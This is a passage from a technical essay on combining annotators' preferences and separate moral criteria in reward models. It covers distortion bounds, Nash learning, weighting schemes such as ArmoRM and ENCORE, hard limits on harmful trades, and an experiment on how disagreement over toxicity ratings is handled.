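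*MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin training generalises the weighted sum. The lowest group score is the lowest weighted average that any weights could give, so MaxMin training in effect searches for the weights under which the policy does worst. In the affair case, it ends with weights of 0.4 on the group of 55 and 0.6 on the group of 45, and these weights would be the same if the groups were 99 and 1. *MPO* also reports that both methods are expensive and unstable to train, and proposes mixing preferences after training instead.

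### What comparison data can reveal

All this assumes that the developer knows each group's benefits. Often each annotator makes only one comparison, or the dataset doesn't record which comparisons came from the same person. In the following three populations, people choose between answers X and Y, and anyone who is indifferent picks at random:

| Population | Benefit from X | Benefit from Y | Share choosing X | Answer favoured by the minimum and the product |
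| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 2 for everyone | 2 for everyone | 50% | Neither |
| Split over Y | 2 for everyone | 3 for half, 1 for half | 50% | X |
| Split over X | 3 for half, 1 for half | 2 for everyone | 50% | Y |

The developer sees the same data in every case, and collecting more of it doesn't help. Even the sum can be impossible to recover. Suppose X is better than Y by 4 points for 20 people, and Y is better than X by 0.49 points for the other 80. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 20 of the first group and 30 of the second choose X, so the split is again 50 to 50, even though X's total is about 41 points higher.

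A second judgement from each person helps because it shows how their answers are related. If the developer asks the same question again in different words, people with firm views nearly always give the same answer, while people who pick at random do so half the time. Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and therefore to apply any welfare function. A single comparison is also enough if people can say whether their preference is strong.

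These results depend on assumptions that moral questions may not meet. Each person's benefit must be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer must be able to find a pair of answers that tests any combination of those features. Everyone's weights must also form a vector of length 1, so a person who cares intensely about one feature cares less about the others. Under the same assumptions, one ordinary comparison per person is enough for the sum of everyone's benefits, but not for rules that take inequality into account.

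*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people to pick the best of three answers is also sufficient under its own model of how people choose. This would distinguish the two populations in the previous section that split 50 to 50 on every pair, because nobody in the first would pick B as the best of three, but half of the second would.

Some apparent disagreement may also come from the form of the question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split reflects lasting differences between people or arises because annotators had to choose, and an "about equal" option would help to separate the two. Halpern and colleagues add that the time people take to answer can indicate how strong their preferences are. Developers should therefore decide before collecting data whether to use the minimum or the product, because later analysis can't recover information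 that the questions didn't capture.

### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far a policy can fall short of the highest possible average benefit when developers have only comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is this ratio for the population in which it is largest:

distortion = highest average benefit a policy could achieve / average benefit the trained policy achieves

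A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. The analysis assumes unlimited data, benefits between 0 and 1, and annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model of their own, so that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))). The number η measures how closely choices follow benefits. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, the letter used above for the price of drifting.)

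They proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

For large η this is close to η/2, written (½ + o(1))η in the paper, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as η grows. Standard Bradley–Terry training does worse. If nothing limits how far the policy can drift, it settles on the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at least (1 − o(1))η and at most the square of the formula above, which is O(η²).

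| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people choose more reliably because, if everyone picks the answer they like better, however slightly, their choices contain no information about how much better they like it. The proof uses a population like the 20 and 80 above. A small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one special answer, everyone else gets a tiny benefit from each of the other answers, and every pair splits 50 to 50. If there are many answers, no method can tell which one is special.

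Limiting how far the policy can drift from its starting point can make Bradley–Terry training much worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in η (e^Ω(η)). Suppose η = 10 and two people in 10,000 get a benefit of 1 from answer B and nothing from A or C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. The starting policy almost never gives C, and the limit prevents training from changing this. If annotators see C 100,000 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend mostly on their comparisons with C. B does slightly better in these because its few supporters prefer it to C, so training moves the policy to B, although A gives people 500 times as much benefit on average.

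If developers choose which pairs of answers to show together, rather than drawing each answer independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η. These are worst cases, and the example requires annotators to compare answers that the policy would hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons match what the starting policy produces.

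### Majority cycles and lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a limit on drifting. It uses majority preferences directly instead of scores, so it can handle majority cycles. Suppose a new group of 100 annotators judges the affair, and answer C leaves the decision to the husband. Twenty rank A over B over C, 45 rank B over C over A, 15 rank C over A over B, and 20 rank A over C over B. Then 55 prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A, so whichever answer is chosen, a majority prefers another one.

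A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability so that no alternative, fixed or random, beats the lottery on average. Here A gets 1/2, B gets 1/3 and C gets 1/6. If C is compared with answers drawn from this lottery, it is compared with A half the time and wins by 20 percentage points, and with B a third of the time and loses by 30. The average gain and loss are both 10 points, so C ties with the lottery, as do A and B. A Bradley–Terry model would instead rank B first, and after strong training the policy would give B almost every time.

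Nash learning applies this idea to a whole policy. The developer trains a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another, then trains the policy against versions of itself, rewarding answers that win. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however small the difference, although exact copies don't.

The guarantee applies to the worst case, and in other cases Nash learning can produce less benefit than standard training. When one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the original affair case that answer is A, even with the ratings that averaged 3.2 for A and 4.45 for B. As with a majority vote on each dilemma, the 45 people who disagree never get the answer they prefer, however strongly they object.

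The objection to a random draw when there is a cycle is that it leaves a moral question to chance. Someone who asks whether to tell his sister expects reasons, and a random draw doesn't provide any. He could also keep asking until he got the answer he wanted. Two people in the same position could receive opposite advice, as they would under the rules for taking turns. But any fixed answer would also be hard to defend, since most of the annotators would prefer a different one. The developer could draw once and always give that answer, which would make the advice consistent, but chance would still determine what it was.

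Some of these conflicts disappear if different people can receive different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example in which half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, whereas one that can use each user's group can reach 1. Their method extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. In a simulation with one comparison per person, based on people's ratings of four coffees, their method had a distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

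Moral advice often affects someone other than the person asking, unlike a choice of coffee. If the man with the unfaithful brother-in-law belongs to a group that prefers waiting, a personalised chatbot will tell him to wait. His sister will then find out a week later because of her brother's views rather than her own.

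## Weighting separate moral criteria within one score

Values can also conflict within one person. The daughter whose father has dementia may want both to be honest with him and to spare him pain, and an annotator who picks one answer overall has already weighed the two. A developer can instead collect a separate rating for each criterion, train a reward model to predict each rating, and combine the scores with a formula. The usual one is a weighted sum:

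R(y) = w₁ × r₁(y) + w₂ × r₂(y) + … + wₖ × rₖ(y)

Here r₁(y) is answer y's score on the first criterion and w₁ is that criterion's weight. The weights usually add up to 1. Suppose the father's case has two criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that are more honest or do less harm:

| Answer | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Total with honesty weighted 0.4 | Total with honesty weighted 0.6 |
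| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell him the truth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Say that she is out | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The ranking reverses when the honesty weight passes 0.46. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the truth over the lie by 0.45 under the first weight and by 6 under the second.

### Why a weight means nothing without a scale

Doubling every honesty score has the same effect as doubling the honesty weight, because w × 2r = 2w × r. If honesty were scored from 0 to 2 in the example and its weight stayed at 0.4, the truth would total 0.90 and the lie 0.70. The developer would in effect have raised the honesty weight from 0.4 to 0.57.

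The score scales of real reward models differ by much more than a factor of two. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining the inside of reward models, measured the average score gap between better and worse answers in two open models. The gap was 4 to 10 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. Adding the two scores with equal weights would in practice mean using Skywork alone. Both models score overall quality, but the same can happen when a developer trains one model for honesty and another for harm.

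With Bradley–Terry scores, the scale also depends on how much annotators agree. If 95% of them agree on which of two answers is less harmful, the fitted gap between the answers' harm scores is 2.9. If 73% agree on which is more honest, the gap between the honesty scores is 1. Equal weights then make harm count about three times as much as honesty in that comparison.

When some criteria's scores vary more than others', a common remedy is to divide each criterion's scores by their standard deviation. This is also a choice of weights. If almost every answer in the data is honest, honesty scores barely vary, and dividing them by their small standard deviation turns trivial differences in honesty into large ones.

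### How developers set the weights

Equal weights can still favour one moral concern over another, depending on how finely the developer divides the criteria. A developer who scores physical, emotional and financial harm separately, but honesty as a single criterion, gives harm three quarters of the total weight. Setting the weights by hand at least makes the moral judgement explicit, although many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients couldn't put precise numbers on what mattered to them.

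Another option is to try many combinations of weights and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark. With ten criteria and weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, there are 92,378 combinations. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also objects that this risks data leakage, because the developer tunes the weights on the data that should test them. The people who built the benchmark then decide, probably without knowing it, how much a criterion such as honesty counts.

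A developer can also learn the weights from overall preferences by keeping the criterion scores fixed and choosing the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the truth to the lie in the father's case, and 73% prefer the more honest of two equally harmless answers whose honesty scores differ by 0.5. Weights of 2.0 on honesty and 1.6 on avoiding harm, a split of about 56% to 44%, reproduce both results. This largely removes the problem of scale, because doubling the honesty scores would halve the fitted weight. But only comparisons in which the criteria conflict can show how people trade one against the other, and a dataset may contain few of them.

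All these methods can produce one fixed set of weights for every question. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this is too rigid, since safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, sets the weights afresh for each prompt:

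1. The researchers took an existing reward model built on Llama 3 8B, a small open language model from Meta, and kept its internal settings fixed. They added a layer that outputs 19 scores and fitted it to ratings from eight datasets, which they had converted to a common scale from 0 to 1.
2. Most of the scores rose with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the correlation disappeared.
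3. A small neural network, called the gating network, reads the prompt but not the answer. It outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.
4. The final score is the weighted sum. The researchers trained the gating network with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million overall preferences, leaving everything else fixed.

Of the 19 scores, only honesty, truthfulness and safety are moral criteria. The others cover qualities such as coherence, following instructions and the readability of code. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for honesty and truthfulness, so these two scores reflect a language model's judgements. About 200 annotators in the United States rated five other criteria, including helpfulness and correctness.

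ArmoRM's weights can be inspected, but they can be hard to interpret. In a blog post by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), the example prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest weight is 0.20 on code complexity, followed by −0.11 on verbosity and 0.08 on following instructions. The correction for verbosity can make a final weight negative. Either the code score measures something other than code, or it varies so little between answers to this prompt that its weight hardly matters. The weights alone don't show which explanation is right, so researchers also have to test whether each score measures what its name suggests.

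On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, ArmoRM reached 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the weights, because ArmoRM also learned from many more ratings. Li and colleagues later compared a gating network with equal weights on the same ten safety scores, and found that the gating network was 86.0% accurate and equal weights were 85.5% accurate.

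### Lowering the weight of evenly spread ratings

Li and colleagues' own method, ENCORE, calculates the weights from the ratings without any further training. It gives less weight to a criterion if its ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −sum over all rating values of p × log p

where p is the share of answers that received that rating. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Each criterion's weight is then

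wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / (sum of e^(−Hⱼ/τ) over all criteria j)

The number τ, which the researchers set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. Suppose one criterion's ratings are spread evenly over five values (entropy 1.61), and another's are 90% one value and 10% a second (entropy 0.33). With τ at 2, their weights are 0.35 and 0.65. With τ at 0.5, they would be 0.07 and 0.93.

The researchers combined two datasets of human preferences about safety, containing about 70,000 pairs of answers. They chose ten rules with GPT-4's help, on subjects such as privacy and discrimination, and had Llama 3 70B rate every answer from 0 to 1 under each rule. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were worse at picking out the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 across the ten rules.

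They then trained reward models to predict the ten ratings, and compared ways of weighting them on RewardBench's safety questions, starting from two versions of Llama:

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Gating network | 86.0% | Not reported |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
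| Best model with a single overall score | 82.7% | 79.3% |

ENCORE came first in both comparisons. With Llama 3.1, about three quarters of its advantage over equal weights came from one of the five groups of questions, where accuracy rose from 79% to 92%. With Llama 3, most of the advantage came from harmless questions that sound dangerous, where accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. Random weights also beat equal weights with Llama 3, so equal weights were a weak baseline in that comparison.

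The theoretical argument for ENCORE is less convincing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that training gives almost no weight to a rule that doesn't rate preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The proof assumes that a rule with high entropy is effectively guessing, which isn't generally true. A rule that gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one is always right, but it has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. A rule that gives every answer 0.9 can't tell answers apart, but it has zero entropy and receives the highest weight. The researchers think a capable model would rarely give constant ratings. The correlation they found is evidence about these particular rules and raters, so someone using other criteria would need to check it again.

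### Criteria that divide people

Entropy in ENCORE measures how much one model's ratings vary from answer to answer, not how much people disagree about an answer. Still, ENCORE's justification is that less accurate criteria deserve less weight, and learning the weights from overall preferences follows the same principle. Whether this is reasonable for a moral criterion depends on why the criterion predicts badly.

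A criterion may predict annotators' choices badly because it is poorly measured. If a language model rates loyalty almost at random, its loyalty scores add noise, and lowering their weight makes sense until somebody finds a better way to measure loyalty. Or people may not care about the criterion, in which case a developer who wants to follow their preferences should give it little weight. But a criterion can also predict badly because people care about it in opposite directions. If half the annotators favour answers that defer to parents and the other half favour answers that encourage independence, the deference score predicts 50% of their choices and gets a fitted weight of zero, even though deference may decide every annotator's judgement.

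These cases all have the same accuracy across all annotators but differ in accuracy for individual annotators. If deference predicts one person's choices 90% of the time and another's 10% of the time, the score is measuring something real, and the two people disagree about the value of deference. Discounting the criterion would repeat the mistake of treating dissenting annotators as unreliable. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a rarely relevant criterion should count when it applies. A rule against betraying confidences, for example, may be irrelevant to 99% of comparisons and decisive in the rest.

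A developer can keep divisive criteria by fitting separate weights for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a proof of concept that uses six criteria from moral psychology called moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each annotator has one weight per foundation, which may be negative. Each annotator's weighted sum ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so nobody gains influence by having larger weights, as in virtual democracy.

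Freedman simulated the annotators by setting typical weights for people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, drawing individual annotators at random around them, and generating their choices between answers. A typical 16th-century traditionalist had a weight of 1.2 on purity and −1.0 on equality, while a typical 21st-century progressive had −0.6 and 1.2. Averaging the two gives weights of only 0.3 and 0.1, which describe someone who hardly cares about either. The fitted weights ranked 86 to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true weights.

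Juries of 30 then voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules did so on one question out of three. In the mixed jury's votes on gender equality and marriage, the 16th-century jury's favourite won most often under the two rules that rely on first choices, while the 20th-century jury's favourite won most often under the Borda and Copeland rules. The choice of aggregation rule therefore remains as important when everyone's criteria are kept. Freedman designed both the annotators and the answers' scores on the six foundations, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about what people value in any century.

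### Combining human preferences with a moral theory in driving decisions

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used judgements from only two people. Their system chooses whether a car that can't avoid a collision should stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained it on a weighted sum of two rewards, setting the weights by hand at 0.3 for a basic safety reward and 0.7 for a reward model trained on human preferences. Before adding the two, they standardised the reward model's scores and capped them at −3 and 3.

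The two raters were college students who had never studied moral theory. They compared the car's actions in scenarios from a set of 200 built by the researchers, and chose the more ethical one. The trained system took the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians in 42.5% of test cases. When the researchers removed the human preferences and trained the system directly on the other reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

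Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the system learned this from them. This may be right, but a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the system swerved right but never left, when left was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, so part of the result may be a training failure. They tested the preferences only at weights of 0.7 and zero, which doesn't show how behaviour changes in between.

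### When a grave wrong can be outweighed

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter that will persuade his confused aunt to sign her house over to him. One answer is an excellent letter. The other declines to write it and explains how the aunt can get independent legal advice. A developer scores both on three criteria:

| | The letter | The advice | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness to the user | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
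| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.7 | |
| Avoiding harm | 0.1 | 0.7 | |
| **Weighted sum with equal weights** | 0.67 | 0.63 | The letter |
| **Hard limit: at least 0.3 on avoiding harm** | Excluded | 0.63 | The advice |
| **Minimum** | 0.1 | 0.5 | The advice |
| **Product** | 0.09 | 0.245 | The advice |

Under a weighted sum, a response that violates one criterion still scores higher whenever its weighted gains on the other criteria exceed its weighted loss on that one. Raising the weight on avoiding harm from 0.33 to 0.37 would fix this case, but not if the letter were slightly better. The protection also weakens as the developer adds criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria scored from 0 to 1, falling from 1 to 0 on one lowers the total by less than gaining 0.12 on each of the other nine raises it. To rule out every such trade, the criterion would need more than half of the total weight. If the scores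 have no upper limit, as with Bradley–Terry scores, no finite weight is enough.

A hard limit excludes any answer that scores below a threshold and ranks the rest, so an excluded answer cannot win by being more helpful. The drawback is that the result depends on the threshold and on the accuracy of one score. If a reward model wrongly gives the letter 0.31, the letter passes and then wins. Sometimes no answer passes, so the developer needs a fallback. Refusing is one option, but it can also do harm, for example if somebody is asking what to do about an overdose.

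In training, developers can approximate a hard limit with a very large penalty. Mbrice and colleagues include an optional penalty of 100 points, off by default, for swerving into a pedestrian. The capped human preferences can contribute a difference of at most 4.2 points, so they could not outweigh the penalty when the collision is certain. But if a system had to estimate the risk and put the chance of hitting someone at 4%, the expected penalty would be only 4 points, and a strong enough preference for swerving would outweigh it.

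Logical combinations require an answer to be good on every criterion. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this by comparing each score with that of a reference answer and then adding up the results:

u(y) = sum over all criteria of log σ(r(y) − r(reference))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(y) − r(reference)) is the chance that people would prefer y to the reference on that criterion. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying them, so the total represents the chance that y is good on all the criteria. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 99% of the time on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. Both answers have a total raw score of 4.39, but their chances of being good on both criteria are 0.81 and 0.45, so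 the balanced answer has the higher transformed total.

This formula assumes that judgements on the criteria are independent once the answer is fixed. If 70% of people find an answer honest and 70% find it harmless, the formula estimates that 49% find it both, but the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The formula can also rank a gravely wrong answer first if the alternative fails on another criterion. An answer with a 2% chance of being judged harmless and a 99% chance of being judged helpful scores about 0.02. A refusal with a 99% chance of being judged harmless and a 1% chance of being judged helpful scores about 0.01, so the harmful answer ranks higher.

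*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule between a weighted sum and a hard limit. The rule penalizes low scores more steeply below a threshold and gives less and less credit for further gains above it. In the main test, which transformed only the harmlessness score, the threshold was 0, scores below it counted double, and scores above it became log(r + 1). Improving harmlessness from −2 to 0 then gains 4 points, while improving it from 0 to 2 gains only 1.1. Three extra points of helpfulness can still make up for one lost point of harmlessness, so the rule penalizes harmful responses more heavily but doesn't exclude them.

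The researchers trained one version of a small model, Gemma 2B, on this reward and another on a plain sum, using reward models fitted to human comparisons. A larger Gemma model judged the answers from the version trained on the new reward to be more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%. When the researchers removed the steeper penalty but still discounted high scores, the model avoided answering far more questions and its helpfulness fell sharply.

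None of these formulas can determine which wrongs a developer should let other qualities outweigh. Most people would accept a little dishonesty in a response that was kind enough, but few would accept one that helped defraud an aunt, no matter how clear it was. A hard limit on dishonesty strict enough to prevent help with the fraud could also stop the chatbot from ever suggesting that the daughter tell her father his wife is out, however much distress that would spare him.

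## Testing how far the choice changes what the model does

The cases of the father with dementia and the unfaithful husband show that a different weight or rule can reverse which answer a reward model prefers. They don't show how often this happens with real judgements. On most questions every sensible rule might pick the same answer, and other parts of training might matter more. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the weight or only the rule.

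### A sensitivity test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether soft labels and majority labels lead to different behaviour. A test could run as follows:

1. Fix the judgements, the base model and the training settings, so that only the labels differ.
2. Set aside test questions with two candidate answers each, and have a large panel judge them. Call a pair easy if at least 90% of the panel agrees, and contested if the panel splits 60 to 40 or closer.
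3. Train several reward models on each kind of label, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new output layer.
4. Compare the reward models two at a time and count reversals, meaning test pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders.
5. Train a policy on each reward model, have it answer every test question many times, and compare how often each answer comes up.

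The panel has to be large because small ones often look unanimous on contested questions.

The developer needs several seeds because two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Contested pairs tend to have small score gaps, so they are also the pairs that chance reverses most easily. The following results are invented:

| Two reward models trained with | Reversals on contested pairs | Reversals on easy pairs |
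| --- | --- | --- |
| The same labels and different seeds | 12% | 1.0% |
| Different labels and different seeds | 18% | 1.2% |
| Difference | 6 points | 0.2 points |

A developer who trained only one model of each kind would find reversals on 18% of the contested pairs and might attribute them all to the labels, although two thirds would have occurred even with the same labels. Reporting one figure for the whole test set would make the labels' effect look too small. If a tenth of the pairs are contested, the overall reversal rates are 2.1% with the same labels and 2.9% with different labels, a difference of only 0.8 percentage points.

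The subtraction has an exact meaning. For one test pair, let p be the share of seeds with which soft labels put the first answer on top, and q the share with which majority labels do. Then

reversals between models with different labels = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

reversals between models with the same labels = 2p(1 − p) for soft labels and 2q(1 − q) for majority labels

and the first quantity minus the average of the other two is (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, models with different labels disagree 58% of the time, models with the same labels disagree 33% of the time on average, and the difference is 0.25. If the labels have no effect, the difference is zero however noisy the training is. The 6 points in the invented table could mean that the labels always reverse 6% of the contested pairs, or that they shift the chances on every contested pair by about 24 percentage points. The developer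 can distinguish these possibilities by looking at the pairs individually.

Counting reversals in the reward model can overstate or understate the change in behaviour, so the test includes the policy. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a score gap of 0.05 in favour of the first becomes a gap of 0.05 against it. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 62% of the time before the reversal and 38% afterwards. With β at 0.02, the figures are 92% and 8%. Behaviour can also change without a reversal. If the gap grows from 0.1 to 1 with β at 0.1, the favoured answer's share rises from 73% to more than 99.99%.

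### Five ways of handling disagreement about toxic answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, ran an experiment close to this design. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender, including a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An open model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to take on a persona, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that an answer was toxic, which the instructions defined as rude, disrespectful, threatening or attacking a group.

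The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained with DPO, so there was no separate reward model. An answer with a lower toxicity rating counted as preferred to one with a higher rating. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The changes below are relative to the same models before training, pooled over all seven:

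| Method | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and by about six times as much as keeping only unanimous answers. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that preserving it makes models safer.

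The poor result for unanimous answers probably has more to do with how little data there was. Ali and colleagues don't report the size of each training set, so the label counts in the table are calculated from their totals. They found disagreement on 84.5% to 86.2% of the 1,761 answers, depending on the quality being rated, which leaves about 240 to 270 unanimous answers. DPO also needs two rated answers to the same prompt. If agreement on one answer is unrelated to agreement on the other, only about 2% of the possible pairs remain. A model trained on so few examples would change little under any rule. The disagreement rate also includes small differences, since a 4 and a 5 for the same answer count as disagreement.

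Majority voting had a different problem. It often produced ties, because each answer had only about three raters and five possible ratings. If the raters give 1, 2 and 5, for example, a random tie-break labels the answer 5 a third of the time. In these cases majority voting is the same as picking one rater at random, which may be why the two methods performed so similarly. Majority voting would behave quite differently with 100 people choosing between two answers.

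The result for mean ratings fits the researchers' conclusion less well. Averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per answer and erases the disagreement between raters. Yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, and Ali and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from less noisy labels. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random, so the two answers in a training pair usually had different raters. A strict rater for one and a lenient rater for the other could reverse their order. Averaging three ratings or training on all of them reduces this problem.

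The researchers also don't report repeating any training run with a new seed. Testing seven models partly makes up for this, since chance is unlikely to push all seven in the same direction. But all seven learned from the same five datasets, so a chance skew in how ties were broken would have affected every model. The runs also seem to have differed in ways unrelated to the ratings. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, in subjects the ratings didn't teach, such as history and science, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, scored 56.9% before training, 51.4% after training on unanimous answers and 59.4% after training on every rating.

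### Rating scales and groups of annotators

Ali and colleagues also varied the rating scale. They converted the five-point ratings to three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and to two, leaving out the neutral ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The smaller drop with two points may be partly due to the missing neutral ratings. Ali and colleagues report almost the same p-value for five points against three (0.0140) as for five against two (0.0141), although the first difference is less than half as large, and they describe only the first as marginal. One of the p-values may be a misprint. Every version started from the same five-point ratings, so the experiment shows the effect of discarding detail afterwards. People who had only two options might have judged differently.

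In a third experiment, the researchers trained each model on the ratings of a single group, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups they compared. For gender they measured toxicity. For politics and ethnicity they measured emotional awareness, meaning whether an answer recognised and considered the user's feelings. They scored each answer 0 or 1 on emotional awareness, so the average is the share of answers that passed. In a fourth experiment, they replaced DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

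| Comparison | Measure | Size of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO and GRPO, both trained on the two qualities together | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Every rating and majority voting | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Five-point and two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Women's and men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' and conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White and Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |

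Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic, and models trained on liberals' or white participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. The first four differences share a scale, and among them the technical choices had larger effects than the annotators' gender. The last two are on a different scale, but they can be compared with the others as fractions of the total effect of training. Training on everybody's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083, and the gap between liberals and conservatives is more than half that. The gap between women and men is about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity. Ali and colleagues varied the aggregation method only for toxicity, so their results can't show whether the method matters more than the choice of group for emotional awareness.

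The differences between the participants themselves look much bigger, but they are on yet another scale. The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, based on an odds ratio of 0.82 from a regression. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, this ratio implies that about 45% of men do. Likewise, the 44% higher ratings for emotional awareness among Black participants correspond to a rise from 50% agreement to about 59%.

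It is also unclear why the models differed. Conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. A general tendency to rate higher can't explain this, because DPO uses only which of two answers was rated higher, and that stays the same if a group rates everything one point higher. The groups must have ranked the answers differently, or the training sets must have differed in some other way.

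The gap of 0.046 between the models trained on white and Black participants' ratings may partly reflect small samples. The study had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness for 1,761 answers, and the matching set from white participants was no larger. Because answers were assigned at random, the two sets mostly covered different answers. Agreement within groups was also modest. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Splitting white participants at random into two sets of 138 and training a model on each would show how much models differ without any difference in group. If those two models differed by 0.04, the gap of 0.046 would be weak evidence of a difference between the groups. The published experiments include no such control.

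### Why lower toxicity isn't the same as following the annotators

The study used only uncensored models, some of them altered to remove their tendency to refuse. They had plenty of room to improve, and nearly any reasonable feedback would have helped. Training on emotional awareness alone lowered toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on one rater's toxicity ratings and almost as much as majority voting. A model can evidently become less toxic without learning much about how annotators judge toxicity.

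Lower toxicity can mean that a model follows its annotators less closely. If most annotators accept a blunt answer to an insulting question but the scoring model rates it as toxic, a method that captured the annotators' view would score worse in this experiment. Similarly, if men are less inclined than women to find answers toxic, a model that keeps more of the answers men accept may represent them better.

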